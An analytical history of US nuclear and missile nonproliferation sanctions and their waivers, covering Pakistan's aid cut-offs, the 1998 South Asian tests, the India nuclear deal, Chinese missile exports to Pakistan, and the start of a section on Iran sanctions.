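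Neither the 1979 nor the 1990 aid cutoff is a fair test of whether a firm threat deters. The 1979 penalty took away only a modest aid programme, and Carter's officials were discussing a waiver within months. State Department analysts later wrote that Pakistanis saw his offer of new aid as "peanuts". By 1990 far more money was at stake, but Pakistan already had what the threat was supposed to prevent, so ending aid could no longer deter it and could only compel it to reverse course. In 1995 the Brown Amendment eased that pressure by exempting most economic aid from the Pressler penalty, although Pakistan still had its nuclear programme.

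The best time to test a firm threat would have been between 1982 and 1985, when Pakistan had bomb designs but not yet enough enriched uranium, and stood to lose about $600 million a year in aid. As late as 1986, Adelman thought real pressure might persuade Zia to choose the aid over the programme, but the intelligence bureau had judged in 1981 that Pakistan would not give the programme up. Reagan never offered Zia that choice, so nobody can say with confidence who was right. Given the evidence on Pakistan's motives, the programme would probably have survived a cut-off, perhaps at a slower pace.

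There is less evidence for the opposite claim, that aid itself would make Pakistan feel secure enough to do without a bomb. The State Department had hoped in 1981 that a closer relationship would give Pakistan reasons to forgo or at least delay a test, and in 1984 its analysts thought that conventional weapons could make the nuclear option less attractive. Pakistan accepted the weapons, including F-16 fighter aircraft, and enriched uranium anyway. Aid may also have helped to pay for the nuclear work. James Woolsey, a later CIA director, told Glenn that Pakistan had received about $19 billion from all donors since 1980. Some 14 per cent of this, or about $2.7 billion, came as loans and grants not tied to particular uses. Rydell quotes Woolsey's explanation that this could in theory free an equal sum for the nuclear programme.

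### What the conditions restrained

The best evidence that the conditions worked is that Pakistan did not test a nuclear device while it was receiving aid. Lewis Dunn, an incoming official at the arms control agency, had predicted in June 1981 that it probably would once it had enough material. Testing was the one act for which the president could not grant a lasting waiver by himself, and Haig had said that a test would probably end American aid. Pakistan did exceed the limit on enrichment, where presidents had the power to continue aid and used it.

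Pakistan had other reasons not to test. A test might have provoked India into testing again, building an arsenal or attacking Kahuta. American intelligence also reported significant Chinese help with weapons design, which may have made a test less necessary. In October 1979 Pakistan's foreign minister, Agha Shahi, reportedly told American officials that the value of a nuclear capability "lies in its possession, not in its use". A government that believed this could get much of what it wanted without a test. The threat of losing aid probably strengthened Pakistan's decision not to test, but the documents do not show by how much.

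The Pressler Amendment may have had a smaller effect of the same kind, by giving Pakistan a reason to leave its bomb in pieces. This would have had some value, since an unassembled weapon is harder to use in a crisis, but the amendment did not stop Pakistan from making the pieces. Reagan's warning against transferring bomb technology did not stop Khan's network from helping Iran, which it began doing in the late 1980s, while American aid was still flowing. The evidence that Pakistan's government approved those sales is mostly circumstantial, so they may reflect the government's failure to control the network as much as a failure of deterrence.

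While Pakistan received hundreds of millions of dollars a year in American aid, a nuclear test would have put that money at risk. After Bush stopped most of the aid in 1990, Pakistan had less to lose by testing. Congress added other penalties for testing in 1994, including opposition to international loans, but American military aid to Pakistan had already ended when India tested again in 1998.

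## India and Pakistan after the 1998 tests: automatic sanctions, then exemptions

On 11 May 1998 India announced that it had carried out three underground nuclear tests, and on 13 May it announced two more. Pakistan responded with five tests on 28 May and a sixth on 30 May. In the 1980s US presidents had repeatedly waived the penalties for Pakistan's enrichment programme, but the Glenn Amendment did not let them waive the penalty for a test. Both countries therefore had every reason to expect the penalty when they tested, and it did not deter them.

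### Two days from test to penalty

President Clinton signed the determination against each country two days after its first test. According to Grimmett's *Nuclear Sanctions* (1999), the law gave him little choice. It covered every country that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967, so India counted as a non-nuclear state despite its 1974 test. The president had to impose the sanctions "forthwith". He could delay them once, for up to 30 days of a congressional session, by certifying that immediate sanctions would harm national security. Congress could then hold an expedited vote on letting him waive them. Clinton did not use the delay. The law also contained no procedure for ending the sanctions.

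Congress had withheld the waiver because of Pakistan. Morrow and Carriere (1999), in *The Economic Impacts of the 1998 Sanctions on India and Pakistan*, quote Leonard Weiss, a senior aide to Senator Glenn, who recalled that when Congress tightened the rule in 1981, members doubted that Reagan would punish a Pakistani test while he needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union.

The president could not cancel the sanctions, but his officials had some freedom to soften them. Nobody had used the amendment before, and the administration took until 18 June to announce the details. It let the export credit agencies honour existing commitments. According to Morrow and Carriere, the Treasury eventually interpreted the law in a way that exempted American banks from the ban on lending to the two governments. The law also required the United States to oppose loans from international institutions.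 In July officials said they would only abstain when the International Monetary Fund (IMF) voted on a loan to Pakistan, and argued that this was enough to meet the requirement.

### What India expected

The Indian government knew that American sanctions would follow a test. *Felled by the Fallout*, an August 1998 article by Srinivas in *Business Today*, describes a finance ministry study from late 1995 that the government updated before the tests. The study predicted that sanctions would have only a marginal effect, since American aid was only about $150 million a year and the United States already refused to sell India sensitive technology. It assumed that no other country would impose sanctions. A few days before the tests, Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee warned his finance minister, Yashwant Sinha, to prepare for an economic backlash, as Sinha (2018) recalled in *Can't Tell Anyone,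 Atal-Ji Warned As He Told Me About Nuclear Tests*.

Some Indian officials also expected the sanctions to be brief. On 26 May Pramod Mahajan, Vajpayee's political adviser, said that companies such as Boeing and Enron had political clout and that India would be doing business with them in "4-5 months". Srinivas thought this was a misjudgement, because the sanctions were automatic and the president had little discretion. But Congress passed its first exemption in July, and Clinton announced waivers in early November. Mahajan had correctly predicted that American business would press for relief, and his timing was off by only a month or two. He made the remark after the tests, so it does not prove that the government was counting on early relief when it decided to test.

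India's reasons for testing had been building for years. Fair (2005), in *Learning to Think the Unthinkable*, argues that India's scientists considered the device tested in 1974 too crude to be the basis of a dependable weapon. Prime ministers accepted this as long as India remained free to test later. In 1995, however, the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) extended it indefinitely, and negotiators were already working on a treaty banning all nuclear tests. Indian planners came to see September 1999, when the test ban was due for review, as a deadline for testing. They also expected sanctions to hurt more as India's economy opened to the world, which gave them another reason to test early.

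The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party that had long promised to make India a nuclear power, took office in March 1998. In *Nuclear Developments in India and Pakistan*, Joeck (1999) attributes the tests mainly to the party's new view of India's security, including the long-term threat from China. Fair thinks a different government might have tested too.

The tests that India prepared and then called off are the main evidence that the American threat once worked. Fair's account of these episodes supports that only in part:

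- **1982–83:** Indira Gandhi approved a test and changed her mind within a day. Some analysts think she feared American reprisals at a time when India depended on international loans. No participant has explained the decision, and Washington apparently did not know about it.
- **1995:** American satellites spotted preparations. Clinton telephoned Prime Minister Narasimha Rao and urged him not to test, and Rao held back.
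- **1996:** Vajpayee, in office for only twelve days, approved tests but postponed them until after a confidence vote, which he lost.
- **1997:** Prime Minister I. K. Gujral refused the scientists' request because he thought a test would lower India's standing in the world.

American pressure probably dissuaded India from testing in 1995, but it is hard to separate the effect of the legal threat of sanctions from that of the president's personal appeal.

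### Pakistan's seventeen days

Pakistan's leaders had seventeen days to decide how to respond to India. Their diplomats regarded sanctions as certain if Pakistan tested, and the finance ministry studied the likely damage, according to *Remembering the Nuclear Tests*, an insider's account from CISS, a Pakistani research centre. The cabinet's defence committee met on 13 May and could not agree. Dawn's *Sartaj opposed N-tests* reports that Sartaj Aziz, the finance minister, opposed a test on economic grounds. But The Independent reported that Pakistan's parties almost unanimously favoured a test, and that there was disappointment in Pakistan that the G8 had not agreed on harsh sanctions against India.

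Clinton tried to offer Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif an incentive not to test. The Los Angeles Times (1998) reported that American officials hoped Pakistan would wait while Congress considered lifting the Pressler Amendment's ban on military sales, which had blocked delivery of 28 F-16 aircraft. Sharif tested before Congress acted. In a meeting that December, he told Clinton that "India forced us", according to a memorandum held by the Clinton Library (1998).

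Washington had also already carried out much of its threat against Pakistan, since the 1990 cut-off had left almost no American aid to withdraw after a test. Pakistan's main weakness was its dependence on the IMF, but the United States held less than 18 per cent of the votes there and needed other countries' help to block a loan.

### What the sanctions cost

India lost very little American aid. The Arms Control Association puts the cut to India's 1998 programme at $12 million in direct aid and $9 million in housing loan guarantees. India's loss of export credit was larger. Morrow and Carriere report that the US Export-Import Bank stopped supporting about $500 million of pending exports.

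The finance ministry's study had been wrong about how other countries would react. Japan cancelled $1.2 billion in development loans, and the other G7 countries joined the United States in opposing new non-humanitarian World Bank loans. India's net capital inflow between April and June 1998 was about $4.2 billion lower than a year earlier, or about 1 per cent of GDP. Morrow and Carriere blame the sanctions for only part of this fall, since the Asian financial crisis, the fear of war and India's own budget also put investors off. India made up the loss by selling more than $4 billion of bonds to Indians living abroad.

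Pakistan suffered much more than India. The American-led coalition held up the remaining $1.2 billion of an IMF credit that Pakistan had been counting on. Pakistan's foreign exchange reserves fell from $1.4 billion in April to $458 million in early November, and the government cut its growth forecast from 6 per cent to 3.1 per cent. The government had made matters worse on the day of its first tests by freezing foreign currency accounts, which stopped Pakistanis abroad from sending money home.

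Share prices show how much investors cared about leniency. The day after the Senate voted to exempt farm credits, Indian shares rose about 12 per cent relative to the international market. Karachi's market rose 10.5 per cent after Clinton announced his waivers in November. Morrow and Carriere conclude that sanctions that are hard to waive do extra damage by frightening investors. In the earlier arithmetic, removing the waiver raises both the cost of the sanction (C) and the chance that it takes effect.

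### How Congress took the penalty apart

Congress passed the first exemption to help American wheat farmers. Pakistan was the third-largest foreign buyer of American wheat, and an auction for 365,000 tonnes was due to close in mid-July. The Glenn Amendment exempted food aid and food exports, but not the government credit that helped foreign buyers pay for the exports. The Senate voted 98–0 to exempt the credit too. The bill became law the day before the auction closed, and American farmers won the contract.

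| Date | Measure | What it allowed | Legal standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 July 1998 | Agriculture Export Relief Act | Farm export credit until 30 September 1999, and permanent relief for medicine and fertiliser | None, because Congress wrote the exemption into the law |
| 21 October 1998 | India-Pakistan Relief Act | Waivers for one year of Glenn, Symington and Pressler sanctions, covering aid, government credit, bank loans and international lending, but not arms or sensitive technology | The president had to consult four congressional committees first |
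| 25 October 1999 | Defence appropriations act for 2000 | Waivers without a time limit for all the Glenn, Symington and Pressler sanctions on the two countries | For arms and sensitive technology, the president had to certify that a restriction would not be in the interests of national security |
| 22 September 2001 | Waiver by President George W. Bush | Relief from the remaining nuclear sanctions | National security, under the 1999 authority |
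| 17 October 2001 | Vote in Congress on Pakistan | A waiver of separate sanctions for the 1999 military coup | New authority from Congress |

Glenn at first threatened to filibuster the wheat bill, and its sponsors dropped a clause that would have let the president waive other sanctions too. Days later the Senate approved a similar clause, proposed by Senator Sam Brownback, while Glenn was away training for a space shuttle flight. The Arms Control Association says that American companies and a growing Indian-American community also lobbied for relief, and that some members of Congress had begun to see India as a counterweight to China.

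The 1998 law did not require India or Pakistan to do anything in return for waivers. Clinton linked his waivers to their commitments on further testing, but the State Department had listed many more goals in June. It wanted both countries to sign the test ban treaty, stop producing material for bombs and refrain from deploying nuclear weapons. According to The Diplomat's *Behind the Scenes of US Nuclear Diplomacy With India* (2024), the American negotiator, Strobe Talbott, failed to achieve key nonproliferation objectives, though his talks greatly improved relations with India. Neither country has signed the treaty, which the US Senate rejected in October 1999.

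The 1999 law removed the one-year limit, including for the older Symington and Pressler sanctions, and extended the waiver power to arms and sensitive technology. As the Arms Control Association points out, Pakistan's position under American nonproliferation law was better than at any time since 1990, only seventeen months after its tests. Clinton used the new power cautiously. On 27 October 1999 he waived sanctions on export credit, investment support, military training and bank loans for India, but only those on bank loans and farm credit for Pakistan, where the army had just seized power.

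The attacks of 11 September 2001 ended that caution. The United States again needed Pakistan's help for a war in Afghanistan, and eleven days after the attacks Bush waived the remaining nuclear sanctions on India and Pakistan. Pakistan badly needed the relief. Carnegie Endowment's *Pakistan's Sanction Waivers* (2001) put its external debt at $32 billion and its debt payments at 60 per cent of government revenue.

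A government considering a test could learn from this that the penalty would come quickly and then shrink. If a sanction's cost would be spread evenly over five years and Congress lifts it after six months, the country bears only a tenth of that cost, even though it could not have avoided the sanction. Morrow and Carriere recommended keeping the sanctions automatic and allowing waivers only through a new act of Congress. But by the time they wrote, Congress had already passed two acts softening the sanctions, and it soon passed a third.

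### The nuclear agreement with India

India was still shut out of trade in civilian nuclear technology, a much older penalty. After its 1974 test, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their rules. In 1978 Congress required most countries that bought American nuclear technology to open all their nuclear facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an arrangement known as full-scope safeguards. The suppliers later adopted a similar rule. India, which had never joined the NPT, refused such inspections.

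On 18 July 2005 Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced a plan to make an exception for India. India would separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and open only the civilian ones to inspection. It would also follow the suppliers' export rules and continue its 1998 moratorium on testing. Warburg (2012), in *Nonproliferation Policy Crossroads*, reports that India's negotiators refused to promise explicitly that India would never test again. Bush wanted India as a democratic counterweight to China and an ally after the 2001 attacks. Warburg notes that few American strategists expected the agreement to do much for nonproliferation.

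The change took three further steps. In December 2006 Congress passed the Hyde Act, which let the president exempt an agreement with India from the full-scope safeguards rule if he determined that India had met certain conditions. The exemption would end if India tested again. On 6 September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed by consensus to exempt India from the group's own safeguards rule. In return India reaffirmed its moratorium on testing and its promises of 2005. It also pledged to support a treaty ending the production of bomb material and not to spread enrichment technology to countries that lacked it. Congress approved India's agreement with the United States on 1 October.

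Supporters argue that the agreement brought India partly into a system it had spent decades outside. More of its reactors came under inspection, and it accepted international export rules. *When Strategic Optimism and Nonproliferation Collide* (Levine, 2015) also counts India's naval cooperation with the United States as a gain for nonproliferation. It criticizes India for not yet adopting the rules of the Australia Group, which controls exports useful for chemical and biological weapons. India joined the group in 2018.

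The exemption had substantial drawbacks. Critics told Congress that India already followed sensible export rules out of self-interest, so its promise to follow them was a small concession. Imported uranium for civilian reactors could also free India's own limited supply for weapons. Still, a government considering building a bomb in 2008 would have had to consider that India had waited 34 years for this trade, and that India's size and position beside China had helped it get the exemption.

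### Who used the precedent

Opponents of the India deal warned that other countries would demand the same treatment or treat the rules as optional. The best evidence for this comes from Pakistan and China. Warburg reports that Pakistan asked Washington for similar exceptions and then contracted to buy reactors from China. China's promises to the Nuclear Suppliers Group seemed to rule out the sale. China said an earlier agreement with Pakistan covered the new reactors, but other governments and outside experts found this hard to believe. Pakistan also blocked talks on a treaty to end the production of bomb material, and suggested it might reconsider if it got a deal like India's. Levine leaves open whether the India deal caused these decisions or only gave Pakistan and China an excuse. Pakistan also had another reason to want more weapons, because it feared an Indian plan for a sudden attack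 with conventional forces.

Iran's negotiators cited India's special treatment when they resisted United Nations sanctions, according to Warburg. But Iran's secret enrichment site had become public in 2002, three years before Bush and Singh announced their plan, so the agreement cannot have caused the programme. Iran had also accepted the NPT's obligations, which India never had. There is little sign that the agreement changed what Iran did.

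The case is weaker still for North Korea, which critics also expected the agreement to encourage. It had left the NPT in 2003 and first tested a nuclear device in October 2006, before Congress passed the Hyde Act. Several non-aligned countries accused Washington of a double standard, but Levine found that only China and Pakistan had used the agreement to excuse specific acts against nonproliferation norms. The exemption did lead Australia, which had refused to sell uranium to India, to sign its own nuclear cooperation agreement with India in 2014.

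### Why neither country has tested again

Neither India nor Pakistan is known to have tested a nuclear device since 30 May 1998. India has had a technical reason to test again, since its scientists have argued publicly over whether one of its past tests was a "fizzle". Fair warned in 2005 that India might want another test to obtain a reliable thermonuclear weapon, which is far more powerful than an ordinary fission bomb. Arms Control Association's *The Risks of Further Nuclear Testing in South Asia* adds that computer simulations may be trustworthy only when scientists can check them against data from real explosions.

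The threat of renewed sanctions may be one reason for the restraint. Under the 1999 law, either country loses its waivers if it tests again. Another test would also put India's nuclear agreement with the United States at risk, and India's economy now depends much more on foreign trade and investment than it did in 1998. India keeps its sanctions relief for as long as it refrains from testing, an assurance that the original Glenn Amendment lacked.

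The timing suggests that sanctions were not the main reason India and Pakistan stopped testing. India declared its moratorium in May 1998, before Congress had granted any relief that a new test could take away, and kept it for ten years before the nuclear agreement took effect. The 1998 tests had already shown that both countries had working weapons, so another test would have gained them less. No major nuclear power has openly tested since 1996, so the first country to resume would attract most of the blame. Pakistan tested in 1998 mainly because India had just done so, and India has not tested since. The risk of losing trade has probably strengthened India's restraint more than Pakistan's, but Indian leaders also remember how quickly Congress relented after the 1998 tests.

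## China's missile and nuclear exports, 1991–2001: sanctions waived in return for pledges

Pakistan wanted missiles as well as bombs, and in the 1990s China supplied them. American law penalised such sales. But China was a large market for American aircraft and satellites, so American companies lost business when Chinese companies were sanctioned, and they lobbied against the sanctions. Between 1992 and 2000 the United States waived missile sanctions on China three times, each time in return for a promise about future exports.

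### How missile sanctions work

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), established in 1987, is a set of voluntary guidelines under which governments limit their exports of missiles and missile technology. It is strictest about missiles that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Category I includes complete missiles of this kind, and Category II covers many of the parts and technologies for making them. Kan (2015) notes in *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* that the regime is not a treaty and has no legal authority.

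Congress therefore added American penalties in November 1990. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1996) sets out how they depend on what a foreign company sold:

| What the president finds | Penalty for the company |
|---|---|
| It sold Category II items | For two years, no American export licences or government contracts for missile equipment or technology |
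| It sold Category I items | For at least two years, no licences for arms or other controlled goods, and no government contracts of any kind |
| Its sale contributed substantially to a missile programme in a country outside the MTCR | A ban on American imports of its products as well |

The president can waive these penalties only by determining that a waiver is "essential" to national security. Countries that follow the MTCR under an international understanding with the United States are exempt. China did not qualify for this exemption because its promises were unilateral.

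Most Chinese arms exporters were state-owned. In 1991 Senator Jesse Helms won an amendment that widened the penalty for countries like China and North Korea, so that a finding against one company would bring sanctions on all government activity in missiles, electronics, space systems and military aircraft. This made sanctions costlier for China and for the American firms that traded with it.

The amendment mattered most for satellites. Some satellite parts are on the MTCR's control list, and the State Department treated them as missile technology even when they were built into a commercial satellite, as the Wisconsin Project's *Testimony* (1998) explains. A Category II sanction could therefore stop American-built satellites from going to China for launch. The state-owned China Great Wall Industry Corporation had just begun selling launches to foreign customers, many of whom wanted to launch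 American satellites.

### Two rounds of sanctions, 1991–1994

In the spring of 1991 American intelligence spotted launch vehicles in Pakistan for the M-11, a Chinese missile that barely met the Category I threshold. On 27 May President George H. W. Bush both announced sanctions and renewed China's normal trade terms. The finding behind the sanctions covered M-11 technology but not complete missiles. From June the sanctions denied China licences for satellites, high-speed computers and missile technology.

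Secretary of State James Baker visited Beijing that November and told reporters that China intended to observe the MTCR guidelines. The Chinese foreign ministry at first said only that China "may consider" doing so. Washington asked for a written commitment, and on 1 February 1992 Foreign Minister Qian Qichen sent Baker a letter confirming the promise. Bush waived the sanctions on 23 March, nine months into a two-year penalty.

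By then the press had reported that China had delivered M-11 guidance units to Pakistan. In November 1992 China delivered 34 complete missiles, according to later testimony by Gordon Oehler, a former head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, cited in Kan's *China's Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (2002). The waiver may have had little to do with this delivery. Pakistan had reportedly ordered the missiles in 1988, before Congress passed the sanctions law. Some analysts thought China was retaliating for Bush's decision that September to sell 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan, though Kan thinks China had probably planned the delivery earlier.

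On 24 August 1993 the Clinton administration found that China had again shipped M-11 equipment and imposed sanctions on 11 Chinese aerospace organisations. A week later Winston Lord, an assistant secretary of state, said that the United States was "ready at any time to sit down with the Chinese" and look for a way to lift them. Hughes and Martin Marietta, two satellite manufacturers, lobbied the administration to allow their exports. In November the administration formally offered a waiver in return for a more detailed promise, but President Jiang Zemin agreed only to further discussions. China had good reason to hold out, since it could see how much the Americans wanted a settlement.

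The United States and China issued a joint statement on 4 October 1994, and the waiver took effect on 1 November, after 14 months of sanctions. China agreed publicly and in writing not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kg for 300 km. That wording settled a dispute over whether the promise covered the M-11, but the statement did not mention missile technology, the subject of both rounds of sanctions.

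After 1994, China took advantage of this gap. In June 1995 the press reported a CIA finding that China had delivered missile parts to Pakistan within the previous three months. American intelligence agencies also reportedly agreed that China was supplying blueprints and equipment for a missile factory there. The Wisconsin Project testimony argued that China had switched to exporting missiles "piecemeal", which risked only the lighter Category II penalty.

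### The satellite waivers

American satellites needed a second waiver. After the Chinese army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in June 1989, Congress suspended several kinds of trade and cooperation with China, including exports of satellites for launch on Chinese rockets. The president could lift a suspension by reporting that doing so was in the "national interest", which is easier to justify than a claim that a waiver is "essential" to national security.

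*China* (Kan 2003) lists 13 of these waivers, covering 20 satellite projects, between December 1989 and February 1998. A U.S. House select committee also counts 13. Bush issued three, for nine projects, and Clinton ten, for 11. The main beneficiaries were Hughes, Loral and Lockheed Martin (including Martin Marietta, which merged into it). Each built satellites for five of the projects, with Hughes and Loral sharing one. Some supporters of the waivers argued that helping American satellite makers served national security, an argument also made in the debate over AI chip licences for China.

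The timing of these waivers weakened the message of the missile sanctions. Clinton issued one less than eight weeks before he imposed the August 1993 sanctions, and another in July 1994, while China Great Wall was still under them. The 1994 waiver lifted only the Tiananmen ban, but China Great Wall could see from it that the White House was preparing for launches to resume.

The last waiver, in February 1998, let Loral export the Chinasat-8 satellite. The Justice Department was then investigating whether Loral and Hughes had illegally shared technical findings with China after a Chinese rocket exploded in 1996. According to press reports, the department strongly opposed the waiver, and Loral's chairman had been the largest individual donor to the Democratic Party in 1996. Loral denied telling China how to fix its rockets, and in 2002 it agreed to pay a $20 million fine in a civil settlement.

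Congress responded in 1998 by requiring a detailed justification for each satellite waiver, covering 13 security and economic questions. Presidents issued no more satellite waivers after that, though from 2001 new missile sanctions would have blocked the exports anyway. By 2016 only two of the Tiananmen sanctions still had an effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2016). Presidents had waived or ended the others, or events had made them obsolete.

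### The ring magnets

Between December 1994 and mid-1995, a Chinese state company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets for roughly $70,000. The magnets were for centrifuge bearings at Kahuta, the enrichment plant that Pakistan had built up in the 1980s while American presidents continued US aid to the country. *The Washington Times* revealed the sale in February 1996. Under the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Act of 1994, the US Export-Import Bank had to stop financing exports to any country that had "willfully aided or abetted" another in getting a nuclear bomb.

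Boeing and Westinghouse told the White House that sanctions would hurt their business in China. Officials reportedly considered imposing sanctions and then waiving them, or limiting them to the China National Nuclear Corporation. Secretary of State Warren Christopher asked the bank to suspend new financing for a month while he sought more evidence. At a White House meeting, CIA director John Deutch reportedly said Chinese officials at some level had probably approved the sale, and Defence Secretary William Perry agreed. The Commerce and Treasury departments and the trade representative's office objected that there was no solid proof.

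On 10 May 1996 the State Department announced that it would not impose sanctions. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pledge by China Averts U.S. Sanctions* reported that Christopher had "finessed the issue". He accepted that a state-owned company had sold the magnets, but found no proof that senior officials in Beijing knew about the sale. China did not admit to it, but promised not to assist nuclear facilities that lacked international safeguards. It had already accepted much the same duty when it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992.

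The decision had the same effect as a waiver. But Christopher made no determination, so nobody had to sign a waiver, and the case doesn't appear in any count of them.

Cases like this make enforcement look stricter in the official record than it is. Suppose Washington learns of ten violations, makes a determination in six and waives the penalty in three of those six. The recorded waiver rate is 50 per cent, but only three of the ten violations are punished. An outside researcher may know about only the six official cases. The violators know what they sold and whether they were punished, so they can estimate the risk better.

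Christopher may have had an honest reason for his decision. The sale was small, the same type of magnet is used in stereos and windscreen wipers, and it is hard to prove what senior officials in another country knew. But the Los Angeles Times called it an "open secret" that the administration feared Chinese retaliation against American companies. Congress soon amended the bank's law to cover "persons" as well as countries, which made it harder to excuse a sale on the grounds that only a company was involved.

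In October 1996 *The Washington Times* reported that the same supplier had sold a special furnace and diagnostic equipment to unsafeguarded nuclear facilities in Pakistan. The State Department replied that it had not concluded China had broken its May promise. It did not say whether the sale predated the promise or violated American law.

### Findings that arrive late

The administration took even longer to reach a finding on the complete M-11 missiles. By the mid-1990s most of the American intelligence community reportedly believed that more than 30 were in crates at an air base in Pakistan, but it had no photographs of them outside the crates. A Category I finding would have stopped far more trade than the earlier sanctions had. In September 1999 the CIA publicly confirmed that Pakistan had the missiles, and the State Department answered that it needed a "high standard of evidence".

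Helms, by then chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had some leverage because the Senate had to confirm Robert Einhorn, Clinton's nominee for assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation. According to the *Far Eastern Economic Review*, the administration agreed to decide on the missiles in exchange for Einhorn's confirmation. It announced its finding in November 2000, eight years after the delivery.

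Delay can weaken sanctions even when Congress sets a deadline. A later law, the Iran, North Korea and Syria Nonproliferation Act, requires the State Department to report to Congress every six months on transfers of weapons technology to or from the three countries. The department must sanction the parties it names or justify not doing so. *Nonproliferation* (2015), a report by Congress's auditing agency, the Government Accountability Office, found that the department had produced 6 reports since 2006 instead of the required 18. The latest arrived in December 2014, 22 months after the previous one, and covered transfers from 2011.

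Late reports also delay penalties, because the department can't impose sanctions under this law until it has named the offender in a report, as GAO explained in 2017. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Royce Demands Obama Administration Comply with Law* called the delays "de facto sanctions relief" and calculated that sanctions came an average of 28 months after the end of the period in which the transfers took place. Sanctions on Chinese companies under this law usually lasted two years, so a company could expect to trade freely for longer than it would later spend under sanctions.

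Al-Monitor (2015) reported that critics suspected the Obama administration of delaying to protect its nuclear talks with Iran. The Tower's *WSJ Editorial* quotes GAO's warning that the delays "could erode the credibility of such threats".

### The bargain of November 2000

On 21 November 2000 China's foreign ministry announced that China had no intention of assisting any country "in any way" to develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. It also promised to publish a list of controlled missile exports. The State Department then said it had found that Chinese organisations had sent complete missiles and parts to Pakistan, and parts to Iran. It waived the sanctions on the Chinese sellers but imposed sanctions on the Pakistani and Iranian buyers. The United States also agreed to resume processing licences for satellite exports, which it had suspended that February.

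China therefore escaped the Category I penalty for the M-11s. China's new promise was broader than its 1994 one because it covered assistance of any kind. But in the first months of 2001 a Chinese company reportedly delivered 12 shipments of missile components to Pakistan. Washington protested in July, and talks in August did not settle the matter. On 1 September 2001 the State Department imposed two years of sanctions on the China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation. Under the Helms amendment, the sanctions blocked satellite exports to China's whole space industry.

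China apparently considered itself free to complete contracts signed before November 2000. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said in February 2002 that China should stop "grandfathering" them. That August, shortly before a summit, China published its missile export rules and a control list modelled on the MTCR's. President George W. Bush doubted that China would enforce the rules and left the sanctions in place.

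### Did the pledges change Chinese policy?

| Sanctions or finding | China's pledge | Time from pledge to waiver | Reported exports to Pakistan afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | To follow the MTCR guidelines | Seven weeks after Qian's letter | 34 complete missiles in November 1992 |
| August 1993 | Not to export missiles that exceed the MTCR limit | Four weeks | Missile parts and factory equipment |
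| November 2000 | Not to help with nuclear-capable missiles in any way, and to publish export rules | Same day | 12 shipments of parts in early 2001 |
| September 2001 | No new pledge | No waiver | Help with solid-fuel missiles in 2003 |

China's defenders in Washington could point to real changes. Each pledge was more specific than the last, and the final one led to published export rules. China also issued nuclear export controls in 1997 and promised not to start new nuclear cooperation with Iran. American officials have made no finding that China sent complete M-11s to Pakistan after 1992. The pledges may have prevented such shipments, but by then Pakistan had already received its order and was building its own factory.

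The Congressional Research Service offered several reasons why China began to cooperate in 1992. China was isolated after Tiananmen, the Gulf War had exposed Iraq's secret weapons programmes, and China feared losing its normal trade terms. The first missile sanctions were also in force, and no president had yet waived them. By 1996 the service thought these pressures had weakened. If its explanation of 1992 is right, the sanctions helped to produce the first pledge while they were in force, and Washington waived them in return for it.

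Washington waived sanctions before it could tell whether China was keeping its promises, and it did so sooner each time. Waiving sanctions in return for a concession can be sensible, but the president could have waited until China had published export rules or gone a year without suspicious shipments. China learned from the early waivers that it could end sanctions by making a statement.

Beijing also seems to have seen its promises as something to trade. Kan observes that China treated nonproliferation more as part of its relationship with the United States than as a commitment to international standards. China tended to issue new export rules just before summits, as it did in 1997, 1998 and 2002. A White House memo leaked in March 1998 proposed a blanket waiver for satellites, a larger launch quota and support for China's membership of the MTCR. In return, China would adopt effective controls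 on missile exports, which it had already promised twice to restrain.

China's missile-related exports continued after presidents became stricter, which suggests that waivers were not the main reason for them. After 2001 the Bush administration repeatedly imposed sanctions on Chinese companies and seldom waived them. About half of the companies on Kan's list were sanctioned more than once, and American intelligence reported in its review of 2011 that Chinese suppliers were still sending missile-related goods to Pakistan.

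However, most of the penalties Bush left in place cost China little. In September 2003 his administration punished NORINCO, a state arms manufacturer, under a provision that could also have banned imports from other parts of the Chinese state. One estimate put the trade at risk at $12 billion. The administration waived that wider ban for a year, extended the waiver five times and made it permanent in March 2007, without pointing to any new Chinese cooperation. The ban on NORINCO's own products remained.

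By 2006 NORINCO and other companies under sanctions had begun to seek American training in export controls, which Kan takes as a sign that the penalties were hurting their business. But in 2011 NORINCO and two other Chinese companies tried to sell $200 million of arms to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya, despite United Nations sanctions. American pressure probably did more to change what China exported, and how openly, than to end its help for Pakistan's missile programme. The early waivers made that help less risky, but China's long partnership with Pakistan gave Beijing a reason to continue even when Washington refused to waive sanctions.

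## Iran: waivers for oil buyers, investors and nuclear cooperation

Chinese companies lost American licences in the 1990s for selling missile technology. In 1996 the United States also began threatening foreign companies with penalties for ordinary business with Iran, such as developing a gas field. A *secondary sanction* like this punishes a third party for dealing with the sanctioned country. A French oil company doesn't need American permission to drill in Iran, but if it drills there, it can lose American bank loans, export licences or government contracts that it may want.

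Washington uses secondary sanctions to deter foreign companies from dealing with Iran and to compel Iran to change its policies by depriving it of those companies' money. A waiver for a company therefore also gives Iran relief, even if Iran has not changed its policies.

### The South Pars waiver

The Iran and Libya Sanctions Act of 1996, later renamed the Iran Sanctions Act, required the president to penalise foreign companies that made large investments in Iran's oil and gas. According to Katzman (2022), in *Iran Sanctions*, the threshold was $40 million in a year and fell to $20 million after the first year because American allies had not joined in. The president had to choose at least two penalties from a list of six, including bans on large loans from American banks and on government contracts. The law set no deadline for deciding whether a company had broken it.

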